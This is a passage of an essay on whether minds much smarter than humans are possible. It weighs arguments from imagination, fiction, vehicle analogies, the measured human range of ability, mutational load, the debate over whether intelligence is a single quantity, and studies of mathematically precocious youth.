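Peter van Inwagen is more sceptical. *Precis of Van Inwagen's "Modal Epistemology"* (2021) argues that we know many possibilities close to everyday life and science, but cannot even reasonably believe claims about possibilities remote from ordinary experience. He compares this to eyesight, which becomes unreliable at long distances. In his view, philosophers who think they can conceive of transparent iron are fooling themselves. Picturing a clear lump and calling it iron leaves out the atoms and electrons that would have to let the light through. Picturing von Neumann with a larger brain similarly leaves out the wiring, the energy supply and the extra years of learning it might need.

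The best reply is that this standard is too strict. *Modal epistemology made concrete* raises doubts that van Inwagen's scepticism can stay moderate, since demanding that much detail also threatens everyday claims about what is possible. People know that their table could break, even though they can't describe its atoms. On Sonia Roca-Royes's account, they know this because another table, made in the same way from the same sort of material, did break, and similar things are susceptible to similar effects. By this method, we can be fairly confident that a von Neumann with slightly more working memory is possible, because people already differ in working memory and his brain was of the same kind as theirs. But the method can't show that a brain the size of a planet is possible, because such a brain doesn't resemble anything we have observed. For possibilities that remote, Bob Fischer holds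 that we need a well-supported theory from which the possibility follows. So the objection weakens the argument most when it relies on the most impressive imagined minds.

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport objects that discussions of superintelligence skip the question of how anyone would build it. He says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once someone convinces him that we are close to cloning dinosaurs. As evidence that superintelligence is far off, he cites coding models that struggled to produce much more than simple demonstrations. That evidence is out of date, since models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. His general point still holds, but only against claims about what people will build. The claim that no mind could be much better than ours is about physical possibility, and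 someone can doubt it without knowing how to build such a mind.

### Evidence that nobody has observed

Being able to imagine the fast von Neumann should not change the odds that the ceiling is high. People easily imagine impossible things, as inventors did when they drew perpetual motion machines for centuries. We are therefore about as likely to be able to imagine him if he is impossible as if he is possible, which makes the likelihood ratio close to 1.

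In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a good example of treating an imagined observation as evidence. Someone claims that if you went to the end of the rainbow, you would find a pot of gold, and that this proves their point. The imagined observation came from the belief, so it cannot support the belief.

One could reply that careful imagining is also a search for obstacles, and that its outcome is a real observation. Suppose that engineers who think through a design would find a fatal flaw 30% of the time if it had one, and never if it didn't. If they find nothing, the likelihood ratio in favour of the design is 1/0.7, or about 1.4. If they would have caught 90% of fatal flaws, it is 10. Physicists can reject a perpetual motion machine almost at once because they have an excellent theory of energy. Nobody has a comparable theory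 of intelligence, so when people look for a fatal flaw in larger or faster minds and don't find one, that is some evidence that such minds could work, but the likelihood ratio is closer to 1.4 than to 10.

### Generalising from fiction

Yudkowsky's essay is mainly about a related error. *Generalization From Fictional Evidence*, by Nesov, Ravid and steven0461, defines it as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements invented for a story, and traces the name to a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2003. Yudkowsky admits he has made this error himself. In one discussion, somebody suggested that the novelist Vernor Vinge didn't expect much from connecting brains to computers, because the most technologically advanced traveller in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* isn't very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that this character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was using facts about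 a fictional character to defend a view about real technology.

Yudkowsky makes the same criticism of his own picture of intelligence. In the essay *My Childhood Role Model*, he describes drawing a line in lectures with a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot and Einstein close together near the left end. Far to the right are a computer the size of Jupiter and Deep Thought, the machine in Douglas Adams's comic novels that deduced the existence of rice pudding and income tax before its data banks were connected. Yudkowsky concedes that "all of this, of course, is the logical fallacy of generalization from fictional evidence". When the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the line in 2006, he objected that Einstein should be far to the right. One reader guessed that Hofstadter wanted the line to be solid up to the last real mind and dotted beyond it, as graphs usually separate data from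 projections. The imaginary machines are not evidence of where Einstein belongs, because whoever draws the line decides how far away to put them.

Yudkowsky argues that science fiction is still useful to people who think about the future, because a reader who has never encountered other worlds, even invented ones, may treat the present as the only way things could be. This defence is fair, but limited. Someone who has never considered a mind beyond Einstein's in effect gives it a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. A novel can correct that, but it gives no basis for choosing between a prior of 1% and one of 90%. Ori Kinberg and Arnon Levy reach a similar view of everyday imagination in *The Epistemic Imagination Revisited*. They deny that imagining something is a distinctive source of knowledge, but allow that it can help to justify beliefs by raising possibilities. Yudkowsky also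 warns that when you imagine what a superintelligence would say, "it is only your own mind talking".

### Too much detail

The detail in fiction is also misleading. A novelist has to choose one outcome, while a forecaster can spread probability over many. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference by parodying a story whose hero carries a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Every detail that makes a scenario easier to picture also makes it less likely. If a story has ten independent details, each 90% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 35%.

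He makes the same point using bits, where one bit of evidence doubles the odds. He treats the idea that AIs will keep people in capsules, as in the film *The Matrix*, as a 100-bit proposition, meaning one possibility among about 2¹⁰⁰. Nearly all the evidence needed to believe it goes into singling it out from the rest, and someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped that step.

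The argument from several enhancements can largely escape this objection. It doesn't depend on any one story coming true in detail, since any mind better than von Neumann's would be enough, and many different stories would each produce one. But vividness can still inflate the individual probabilities. If a well-told story has doubled each of the three numbers used earlier, the correct ones are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the chance that at least one enhancement works falls from 0.88 to 0.58, even if the three enhancements share no obstacle.

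### Who chooses the list?

Whoever makes the argument also decides what goes on the list. An enthusiast could count a brain 20% larger, a brain 50% larger and a brain twice as large as three separate enhancements with a 50% chance each. The formula then raises the probability from 50% to 88%, although all three are versions of the same idea. A sceptic can lower the probability by listing a larger brain's requirements separately, such as enough energy, adequate cooling, workable wiring, a feasible way of learning and a stable personality. If each of these five has an 80% chance of being met, the chance that all are met is 33%.

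However, leaving a mind off the list can only make the total too low, because a better mind can be possible even if nobody has thought of it. An incomplete list therefore gives a minimum, provided its author has judged the individual probabilities well and hasn't counted the same idea twice. The sceptic's list gives no such minimum if it is incomplete, because an overlooked requirement could still make the enhancement fail.

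### Do talents add up?

Talents may be hard to combine, because being better at one thing may make a mind worse at another. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, gives an example in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*. Human languages tend to have about 30,000 common words, and Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could handle many more. Communication would then be faster, because one word could replace a whole phrase. But it would also be more rigid, like technical jargon, because we adjust shades of meaning by changing a word or two within a phrase. The larger vocabulary would also take longer to learn. Wolfram also notes that animals with smaller brains generally react faster, so a larger brain may make fast thought harder to achieve.

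*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 philosophy paper, argues against treating intelligence as a single scale. It argues that excelling at one kind of task doesn't justify assuming broad ability, and that even the most capable AI systems will sometimes fail at tasks that seem obvious to us. If that's right, a mind that combined the talents of the best mathematician and the best general might still lack an ability that both of them had.

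The fact that nobody has ever been the best at everything is little evidence for trade-offs between talents, because we wouldn't expect to find such a person even if talents never competed. On the bell curve, about 1 person in 32,000 is more than 4 standard deviations above average in a given talent. If two talents are unrelated, about 1 person in a billion reaches that level in both, or about 8 people alive today. For three unrelated talents, the figure is about 1 in 32 trillion, so we should expect to find almost no one at that level in all three, whether or not such a person is possible.

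Trade-offs between abilities are most severe when resources are fixed, as they are for a person with limited room in the skull and limited years to study. A computer can be given more memory, so it can store one program for mathematics and another for strategy and run whichever the task requires. The programs then don't have to compete for space, but they may not work well together on a problem that needs both.

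### Restating a belief and extending a mechanism

An imagined enhancement deserves more weight when it extends a mechanism that people already understand. A computer with a faster chip would finish the same program sooner because it would go through the same steps and each step would take less time. Someone might also imagine that von Neumann would be cleverer with a larger brain, but if the only reason given is that larger brains are cleverer, they have just restated what they already assumed.

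Philosophers have debated this distinction in more general terms. Amy Kind argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* (2016) that we can learn about the world through imagination if we let facts constrain what we imagine. In *How Imagination Gives Rise to Knowledge*, Kind's examples include the inventor Nikola Tesla, who claimed that he built and ran machines in his head before making them, and that they invariably worked as he had imagined. Kinberg and Levy reply with a dilemma. If someone imagines a machine by explicitly applying sound principles, then those principles justify the conclusion, and the mental picture serves only as scratch paper. If the principles are implicit, we need evidence that the person's imagination is reliable, and the existing evidence gives little support for that.

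In one well-known experiment, researchers asked people to predict the path of an object shot out of a curved tube. Many of them, including some with a background in physics, said that it would keep curving, but it goes straight. Tesla's record was also mixed. He wrote that his early ideas were mostly delusions, because his vision was clear but his knowledge of principles was very limited. An official review of the papers he left at his death found no sound new methods from roughly his last 15 years. If people can be wrong about tubes and electrical machines when they rely on imagination, there is little reason to trust an unaided picture of a mind larger than any that has existed.

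Faster thought does best on this test, but it supports only a limited conclusion. The fast von Neumann would reach the same ideas sooner, but not necessarily better ones. Not everything he does would speed up, either. If half the time on a project goes into waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks 10,000 times faster will finish it only about twice as fast.

Yudkowsky makes a similar mistake in one of his calculations. If an important insight takes five minutes, a person who is awake for 16 hours a day could have 5,760 of them a month. He admits that humans can't work that efficiently, which he attributes to our having evolved to hunt and argue rather than do science. But the calculation also assumes that an insight takes only those five minutes. If each one needs three weeks of preparation that nobody can skip, any mind working at our speed could have only between one and two a month.

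A larger brain is an intermediate case. Wolfram reasons from artificial neural networks, which have gained new abilities as they have grown, and from an account of what brains do. Some processes are "computationally irreducible", which means that in general the only way to find out how they end is to go through every step. Brains cope because the world also contains regularities that let them skip steps, and Wolfram expects a bigger brain to hold more of these regularities in mind at once. He doesn't think we can know how many would be useful, but one of his examples suggests a test. People could not fly quadcopters until digital controllers took over most of the work, apparently because there was too much to control at once. Researchers could check whether larger artificial networks can control more moving parts, which would replace an imagined case with an observed one.

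Stuart (2020), in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination*, argues that the constraints proposed for separating good imagining from bad rule out either too much or too little. Constraints on which imagined minds to reason from have the same problem. A rule that admits only minds built on known brain mechanisms would exclude every design unlike a brain, and a rule that admits any mind consistent with the known laws of physics would exclude hardly any of the minds people want to argue about.

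### Many fast copies of von Neumann

One version of the argument comes from an online exchange about whether more intelligence keeps bringing benefits. A participant asked what would happen if engineers ran algorithms like those of the human brain on computer chips. There could then be billions of von Neumanns, all thinking faster than he did, and they could copy themselves at will or call up any other human mind whose talents they needed. The participant concluded that such a population would soon be dramatically more capable than human civilisation, and pointed out that this assumes nothing about minds more intelligent than von Neumann's.

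This argument relies almost entirely on extending known mechanisms, since copying software and running it on faster chips are both familiar processes. It also avoids most of the objections above, because it does not require a new kind of mind that might be impossible or a new mixture of talents that might conflict. But it depends heavily on its first premise, that engineers can run something equivalent to a human brain on a chip at a reasonable price.

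The participant's opponent concentrated on economics, arguing that running even one von Neumann costs money. Human groups achieve more than individuals because their members specialise, so a thousand identical physicists would have to retrain before they were much use as a society. The opponent also argued that the first AI systems at a roughly human level would be better than us at some things and worse at others, rather than copies of people.

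In reply to the first point, the participant estimated from the amount of computation a brain does and the price of chips that such a system would be cheaper than hiring a person almost as soon as it was possible. On retraining, the participant's example was von Neumann, who would surely have picked up the database language SQL quickly, though it didn't exist in his lifetime. The participant regards this ability to work out unfamiliar things as the core of intelligence. A copy that wanted to build a chemical factory could make a dozen more copies and send one to study chemical engineering, another accounting and a third automation. The opponent mainly wanted to insist on a significant delay, and the participant had been thinking of a couple of years rather than an instant, so the two sides ended up closer than they began.

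Identical copies would also tend to miss the same ideas, a weakness similar to the shared obstacle described earlier. Suppose a researcher has a 1% chance of finding the idea that solves a problem. If a thousand researchers think independently, at least one of them will almost certainly find it. A thousand copies that think alike still have only a 1% chance, because either all of them find it or none do. Real copies would be somewhere in between, since they would start to differ as soon as they had different experiences. The participant proposed dealing with any inborn weakness by training new systems from scratch with slightly different designs, which would restore some of the independence.

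If the premises hold, the copies would be enough to refute the limited effect claim in many fields, though not in those where the speed of experiments limits progress. But they would not refute the claim that there is a hard ceiling on quality.

### Cheetahs, motorcycles and cars made of jelly

People often argue for imagined minds by comparing them with vehicles. In 2016 the web developer Maciej Cegłowski attacked the fear of superintelligence in a talk, *The Idea That Eats Smart People*, after first setting out the premises of Bostrom's argument as fairly as he could. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from MIRI, a research institute that takes the fear seriously, describes him as sceptical of the usual assumptions and even more sceptical of the extreme-sounding claims people draw from them.

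Cegłowski says that someone who met a cheetah before the industrial age might have thought nothing could go faster. A motorcycle can, but evolution could not produce one without first producing human beings. In the same way, there may be minds far smarter than ours that evolution could not reach but that we could build. He thinks there is probably some natural limit on intelligence, but sees no reason to assume we are near it. The smartest possible mind might be twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart, and he calls this an empirical question that "we don't know how to answer".

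The analogy does show that the best evolved performer need not be close to what is physically possible. But general intelligence has no agreed unit as speed does, so it is unclear what "sixty thousand times as smart" would mean. The analogy also relies on hindsight, because we already know that motorcycles can be built. Before anyone had built one, an imaginary motorcycle would not have been evidence that anything could move faster than a cheetah. An arrow would have been evidence, since an arrow from a good bow is faster than a cheetah and people had been shooting them for thousands of years. A pocket calculator provides similar evidence about thinking, because it is a real object that beats every human at one narrow task.

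Other comparisons would give a different impression. Engineers have far surpassed animals at flying fast, lifting weights and seeing distant objects, but they have built nothing that heals its own wounds, finds its own food and has young, as a cheetah does. A fairer method would be to list the evolved abilities that engineers have seriously tried to match and count how many they have surpassed. If they had surpassed eight out of ten, 80% would be a sensible starting point for a prior about intelligence. The answer would again depend a good deal on who drew up the list.

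Another premise on Cegłowski's list, "Plenty of Room at the Top", concerns hardware. It requires only that computers could in principle become smaller and faster by several more orders of magnitude, and he notes that the known physical limits on computation allow decades of further doubling. Twenty doublings would give a program about a million times as many steps per second, which would support faster thought and make copies cheaper. The premise doesn't cover whether the extra steps would produce better ideas, which depends on the program.

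In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky says that Einstein deserves applause for doing physics with a human brain, much as someone would for building the fastest car ever made entirely out of Jello. He reasons that the brain evolved for chasing deer and arguing over who gets the meat, and he points out how much concentration we need to multiply two three-digit numbers in our heads. This is evidence that the brain is poorly suited to arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain is poorly suited to inventing physical theories. We know that Jello is a bad material for cars because we have seen cars made of steel, but Yudkowsky had no mind better at physics to compare with Einstein's.

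## How wide the human range is and why people differ

Yudkowsky drew Einstein next to the village idiot because he was comparing the design of their brains. In *My Childhood Role Model*, he writes that both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and that Einstein perhaps had some minor genetic differences, or "engine tweaks". A chimpanzee's brain differs far more from either man's. Yudkowsky doesn't say why Hofstadter objected, but anyone comparing what the two men could do, rather than their brain design, would also put Einstein far to the right.

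In AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, the researcher Katja Grace separates these two distances. One is performance on tasks people care about, and the other is development effort, meaning how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. One mistyped character can stop a chess program from making any legal move, so the working and broken versions are almost identical in design but as far apart as possible in performance. Because machines can be close on one measure and far apart on the other, Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could both be right.

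### Measuring the range

In 1935 the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed some of the most widely used IQ tests, tried to measure how much people differ in performance. *The Range of Human Capacities*, the psychologist William Stephenson's review of Wechsler's book of the same name, describes the method. Wechsler gathered about ninety sets of measurements, on groups ranging from roughly 200 to nearly 100,000 people. In each set he took the values for the 2nd and the 999th person out of every 1,000, leaving out the most extreme case at each end, and divided the larger value by the smaller.

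| Measure | Larger value divided by smaller |
|---|---|
| Height of American soldiers | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than they think. He had earlier suggested that the ratio between the top and bottom of the human range never exceeds 2.718, the base of natural logarithms. His own result for hard learning contradicts that limit.

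Stephenson admired the work but thought the small ratios came partly from the choice of units. About 400 applicants to University College London took an intelligence test each year. The 2nd and 999th people in a thousand scored 50 and 400 on it, a ratio of 8. A test with more questions would have widened the gap, because the quick candidates would have gained more points while the slowest would not.

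The ratio for IQ means even less, because the scale has no natural zero. On a modern test, Wechsler's two people would score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If the test makers had set the average at 1,000 instead of 100, the same two people would score 957 and 1,043, and the ratio would be 1.09. Wechsler thought of mental capacity as something like the volume of a skull or a pair of lungs. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with him, and in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity* he calls this view a turning point in the history of IQ testing.

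How wide the range looks depends as much on the difficulty of the task as on the unit. Grace mentions one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored nothing and somebody scored 100, so no ratio can describe the gap between them. Suppose that one student's odds of solving any problem are 99 times another's. On an easy problem, the weaker student succeeds 99% of the time and the stronger one 99.99%, so they look equal. On a hard problem, the weaker student succeeds 0.1% of the time and the stronger one 9%, so the stronger one looks ninety times better.

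Similar construction doesn't guarantee similar performance. Runners' bodies have nearly the same design, but according to Grace, the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

### Small differences that multiply

Wechsler believed that a genius has only slightly more capacity than a merely superior person, but that this difference produces a vast difference in output. William Shockley, a physicist who helped invent the transistor, found a way this could happen. In 1957 he reported that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive, who were also the largest group. Zener (1968) developed Shockley's analysis and shows a typical distribution in which more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote most of the papers.

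Shockley inferred that output is the product of several nearly independent factors. A researcher might have to find a good problem, make progress on it, notice a promising result, write it up, and so on. If there are eight such factors and one researcher is a third better than another at each, he will publish about ten times as many papers (1.33⁸). The narrow ranges Wechsler found in single abilities are therefore compatible with the very wide range Shockley found in output.

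Because the eight factors multiply, a mind only 10% better than a top researcher at each would produce about 2.1 times as much (1.1⁸), provided nothing else limited its output. This would hold even if no mind could exceed that 10% on any factor.

The psychologists Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis found that output is lopsided well outside laboratories too. Their 2012 abstract, reproduced in Improbable Research's *O’Boyle and Aguinis want you to know a little something about normality* (2013), covers 198 samples with a total of 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. Individual performance followed a power law rather than a bell curve. Under a power law, each doubling of output divides the number of people who reach that level by the same factor. If that factor is four, someone who ranks 1 in 10,000 produces ten times as much as someone who ranks 1 in 100.

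Beck, Beatty and Sackett replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* (2013) that the extreme skew may come from the measures. They listed seven conditions a measure must meet before anyone can draw conclusions from its distribution, including that it should reflect behaviour and should combine several kinds of behaviour. An election victory, for example, depends on the voters as well as on the politician's behaviour.

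In *The performance distribution in your organisation is not the one you think*, Marritt shows that a sample drawn only from the upper tail of a bell curve is very lopsided, even though the whole population follows the curve. Professional athletes and scientists are such samples, because most people never reach that level. Of all the people more than 2 SD above average in some talent, 94% are below 3 SD, about 6% are between 3 and 4, and only about 1 in 700 is above 4.

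Selection of this kind can explain a lopsided chart, but not the most extreme performers, because the tail of a bell curve falls much faster than that of a power law. Those performers could be explained by several factors multiplying together, or by early success that brings money, collaborators and attention. In either case, we can't infer the tail of ability from the tail of output, and we would need to know the tail of ability to infer a ceiling from the best person on record.

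### Faults in a good design

In a 2015 post for AI Impacts, Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, although some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone nearby has a home-made car that is slower than any of them. Grace argues that its owner shouldn't expect it to overtake the whole yard soon after it passes the slowest. The slow rocket car may only have a broken fuel tank, which takes an afternoon to fix, while engineers took about two centuries from the first car to invent a rocket car.

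She suspects that people differ for a similar reason, which biologists call mutational load:

1. Every child is born with some new mutations that neither parent had.
2. Most mutations that affect the brain do slight harm, just as a random change to an engine rarely improves it.
3. People with more of these mutations have slightly fewer surviving children on average, so selection removes the mutations, but slowly.
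4. The number in the population settles at the level where selection removes them as fast as new ones arrive.

To estimate how much people could vary in the number of harmful mutations they carry, suppose that each child gets one new harmful mutation, and that each mutation reduces its carrier's expected number of children by 1%. A mutation then lasts about 100 generations, so the average person carries about 100 of them. The number varies by chance with a standard deviation of √100 = 10, so nearly everyone has between 70 and 130. The person with 70 is cleverer than the person with 130 only because fewer parts of the same design are faulty.

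This calculation doesn't depend on how hard the design is to improve, or on how capable other designs could be. We would see the same spread of ability either way, so the spread has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is little evidence on either question. Grace adds that this conclusion is only as strong as the case that mutations cause the variation. If people differed because better brain designs had recently begun to spread, that would suggest such improvements are easy to find. Her argument is theoretical, and she leaves it to genetic research to establish how much of the variation mutations cause.

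Mutational load leaves room for better minds with the same human design. In the example, a person with no harmful mutations would be 10 SD above average if every mutation did equal harm. The probability of such a person being born by chance is e⁻¹⁰⁰, so we would never see one. One of Grace's readers suggested that the range a design allows may be wider than the range we see among people, and in this example it is.

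Uneven talents are harder to explain. *Whence Human Talents Neurobiologically* (2025) points out that general faults, such as poor connections throughout the brain, should make people worse at almost everything, yet some people are brilliant in many fields and bad at mathematics. The author finds this confusing and has no good hypothesis.

### Practice and broken parts

People may differ in ability partly because they have practised different things. In *Two explanations for variation in human abilities*, Matthew Barnett argues that the debate confuses competence with the ability to learn, a distinction he takes from the AI researcher Eric Drexler. Even blindfolded, the former world chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat Barnett, but Carlsen has played for several hours a day since he was five. Barnett expects people with the same background and motivation to learn new tasks at roughly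 equal rates.

He also quotes the educator Sal Khan on literacy. About 15% of western Europeans could read 400 years ago, and Khan suspects a clergyman of the time would have guessed that 20% or 30% were capable of learning. With schooling, nearly everyone can learn to read. The range of ability observed at one time can therefore be much wider than the range that would remain if everyone were trained.

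Wechsler's figures are some evidence against the idea that people learn at equal rates, because the ratio for hard learning, 3.81, was larger than the ratios for sorting cards or jumping. But it is still well below the tenfold gaps in Shockley's laboratories, so learning rates might vary less than the skills people end up with.

Barnett attributes the remaining differences between people to broken parts. If you took 100 identical machines and broke a different random part in each, some would stop, some would slow down and others would carry on as before. This may also help explain why a person's talents are uneven, since a fault in one part of the brain need not affect the rest.

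Barnett also suggests that the brightest people are those who can use their brains' full capacity, and that people with no faults would be extremely similar. How close the best people come to that limit depends on how many faults people have. If the average person had only four, about 2% of people would have none, and some 150 million people would be tied for first place. If the average were 100, even the luckiest person alive would have dozens. Barnett doubts that anyone is free of faults. If he is right, there would be no such tie, but even the brightest people would fall short of the limit.

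### Is the range wide compared with other animals?

Scott Alexander was not satisfied with mutational load as an explanation. In his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, he accepts Grace's evidence that programs took decades to cross the human range in several games. He still finds this strange, because if the gap between a mouse and an average person is vastly larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein, programs should have crossed the smaller gap quickly.

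Alexander first considers that our brains may be badly suited to chess. A child whose powerful computer can run only Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would manage only a few operations a second. Perhaps most people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, while masters use more of the brain's real power. He doesn't think this is the whole explanation, because driving uses the vision and movement that brains evolved for, yet self-driving cars seemed to him to have stalled between the worst and the best human drivers.

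Perhaps machines are much better than us at some parts of a task and much worse at others. A self-driving car has faster reflexes than any driver but may cope badly with ice. Alexander was surprised that the average of these abilities so often falls within the human range. One good answer, from a reader of his, is that people only hold contests where both sides have a chance, so they don't match humans against computers at compiling spreadsheets.

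His favorite explanation is that the human range really is enormous. He imagines a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, a village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee would need another 45 at the same pace to reach Einstein. He offers whales as a precedent, since two subspecies of blue whale differ more in absolute size than a bacterium and an elephant do.

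If Alexander is right, evolution raised the intelligence score from about 20 to 200 quite quickly, so intelligence may be easy to increase once a design works, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. A wide human range would then be evidence that there is a lot of room above it. But Alexander made up the scores to show that the idea is coherent, and a different choice of numbers would put Einstein's score close to the village idiot's.

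### A hundred standard deviations

Slate Star Codex cites a calculation by the physicist Stephen Hsu that genetic engineering, taken to its limit, could produce people "a hundred standard deviations above average" in intelligence.

Such a number can arise in a simple model. Suppose that 10,000 places in the genome each have a helpful version and an unhelpful one, that everyone has an even chance of getting either version at each place, and that each helpful version adds one point. The average person then has 5,000 points, and the SD is √(10,000 × ½ × ½) = 50. The cleverest of 8 billion people, at about 6.3 SD above average, has roughly 5,315 points, or only 53% of the helpful versions. Someone with all of them would be 5,000 points, or 100 SD, above average.

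The model assumes additivity, meaning that each helpful version adds the same amount however many others a person already has. Thousands of small genetic differences also affect height, and additivity works well for ordinary heights but fails badly at extreme ones. If men average 176 cm with an SD of 7 cm, a man 100 SD above average would be 8.8 metres tall, five times the average. With the same proportions, he would be 125 times as heavy, but his leg bones would have only 25 times the cross-section.

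Even a slight departure from additivity can matter. Suppose a person's count of helpful versions is x SDs above the average, and their actual ability is x − x²/40.

| Helpful versions, in SD above average | Ability if effects simply add | Ability with slightly diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 |

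The two assumptions give almost the same results among ordinary people. But under the second, ability peaks at 10 SD of helpful versions and is back to the average at 40 SD. We couldn't tell the two assumptions apart from IQ scores, because the scores depend only on rank, and among living people those with more of the helpful versions still rank higher.

The case for moderate headroom is much stronger than the case for 100 SD. Someone with 10 SD of helpful versions would be clearly ahead of the best living person on either assumption. A few men have been taller than 2.46 metres, which is 10 SD above average height, but hormonal disorders caused their growth and seriously harmed their health. Breeders have produced dogs much smaller than any wolf, but they have also produced bulldogs that struggle to breathe.

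### One scale or many tasks

These comparisons of Einstein with mice, and of 10 SD with 100 SD, assume that intelligence is a single quantity. Kelly denied this in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium), where he challenged readers to rank eight very different animals, including an octopus, a parrot and a gorilla, by intelligence. He thought nobody had evidence for any such ranking, and that "smarter than humans" was therefore meaningless. He has since become less certain. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), he writes that we don't know whether intelligence has one dimension or many, or whether current language models achieve 1% or 90% of what is physically possible on their chips.

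The philosopher Tim Crane, interviewed in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (Arnold 2026), goes further. He argues that calling an act intelligent is a judgement about how well someone did it, like calling it moral, and that there is no hidden quantity behind the judgement. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence. That doesn't follow if superintelligence means outperforming people at nearly all cognitive work, because we can check each piece of work without measuring a hidden quantity.

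In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. They see no non-arbitrary way to weight the countless goals and environments into one score. Suppose the best human scores 100 at both mathematics and handwork, while a machine scores 300 at mathematics and 50 at handwork. With equal weights, the machine averages 175, above the human's 100, but if handwork counts for 90%, the machine averages only 75.

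But if the machine scores 130 and 110, it wins whatever the weights are. "Better than any human" therefore has a clear meaning for a mind that leads at everything, and a fairly clear one if it leads at nearly everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that AI will reach that point. They expect it to keep some weaknesses relative to us for as long as its architecture differs from ours.

Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, objects to treating intelligence as an amount. He relies on the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that quantities must be additive as well as ordered, meaning that a larger amount is made up of smaller ones. A two-metre plank is as long as two one-metre planks laid end to end, but nobody has shown that an IQ of 140 is made up of two IQs of 70. Brock compares IQ to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Topaz, corundum and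 diamond are one step apart on that scale, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

Brock criticizes, among others, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who measured language models against the human range. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school student, then extrapolated to later models. This assumes that the steps between school grades are equal increases in a single quantity.

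Brock acknowledges that there is a serious case for a single factor. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. But a correlation among children, who all have the same kind of brain, need not hold for machines, since a pocket calculator is superb at arithmetic but can't read.

If Brock is right, it makes no sense to say that a machine could be a thousand times as intelligent as Einstein, or that the ceiling is only 10% above him. With only a ranking, we can still ask whether anything could be above him, just as a geologist can ask whether anything scratches diamond. For a single task, we can often say more, because many tasks have their own units, such as seconds, errors or problems solved. Even then, the maximum score may be a limit of the test rather than of the ability. The student who scored 100 out of 120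 on the Putnam was close to the maximum, but mathematics has much harder problems than the ones on that paper.

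## Whether greater ability keeps paying off among the most able people

Anyone who thinks that minds better than ours would achieve little more than we do might expect extra ability to bring ever smaller benefits among the most able people. Checking this takes a test hard enough to tell those people apart. If the best students all score near full marks on an exam, their scores will hardly predict their careers, which can make it look as though ability stops mattering.

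In 1971 the psychologist Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth (SMPY), which gave 12-year-olds the SAT, an American university entrance exam meant for 17-year-olds. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) reports that children qualified by scoring in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. Few had studied algebra, so they had to reason their way through unfamiliar problems. A mathematics score of 390 out of 800 put a child in about the top 1% for that age, and a score of 700 put a child in about the top 1 in 10,000. The study has followed more than 5,000 people, some of them for over 35 years.

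By age 33, about 25% of the children from the top 1% had a doctorate (counting law and medical degrees), compared with over 30% of those from the top 1 in 200 and over 50% of those who scored 700 or more in mathematics. About 1% of Americans in general have one.

The three groups took the test in different years, which might explain some of the gap. Lubinski, Benbow and Jonathan Wai therefore compared children within the same group. Those in the top quarter of the top 1% later earned more doctorates and patents than those in the bottom quarter, and more of them had tenure at a leading university.

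*Intellectual Precocity* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2021) also gives results for two groups at the 1 in 10,000 level, 320 people from SMPY and 259 from a similar programme at Duke University.

| Achievement | SMPY group | Duke group | General population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | 44% | 37% | Under 2% |
| At least one peer-reviewed publication | 24% | 39% | Under 2% |
| At least one patent | 15% | 9% | About 1% |

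On some measures, the step from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 makes less difference. After four decades, 4.1% of people in the two SMPY groups with lower cutoffs had tenure at a major research university, according to the abstract quoted in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (2015), which one of the children in the study posted on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science. At the 1 in 10,000 level, 7.5% of the SMPY group and 4.3% of the Duke group had tenure, though they were about ten years younger and some may have gained it since.

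### Terman's missing Nobel winners

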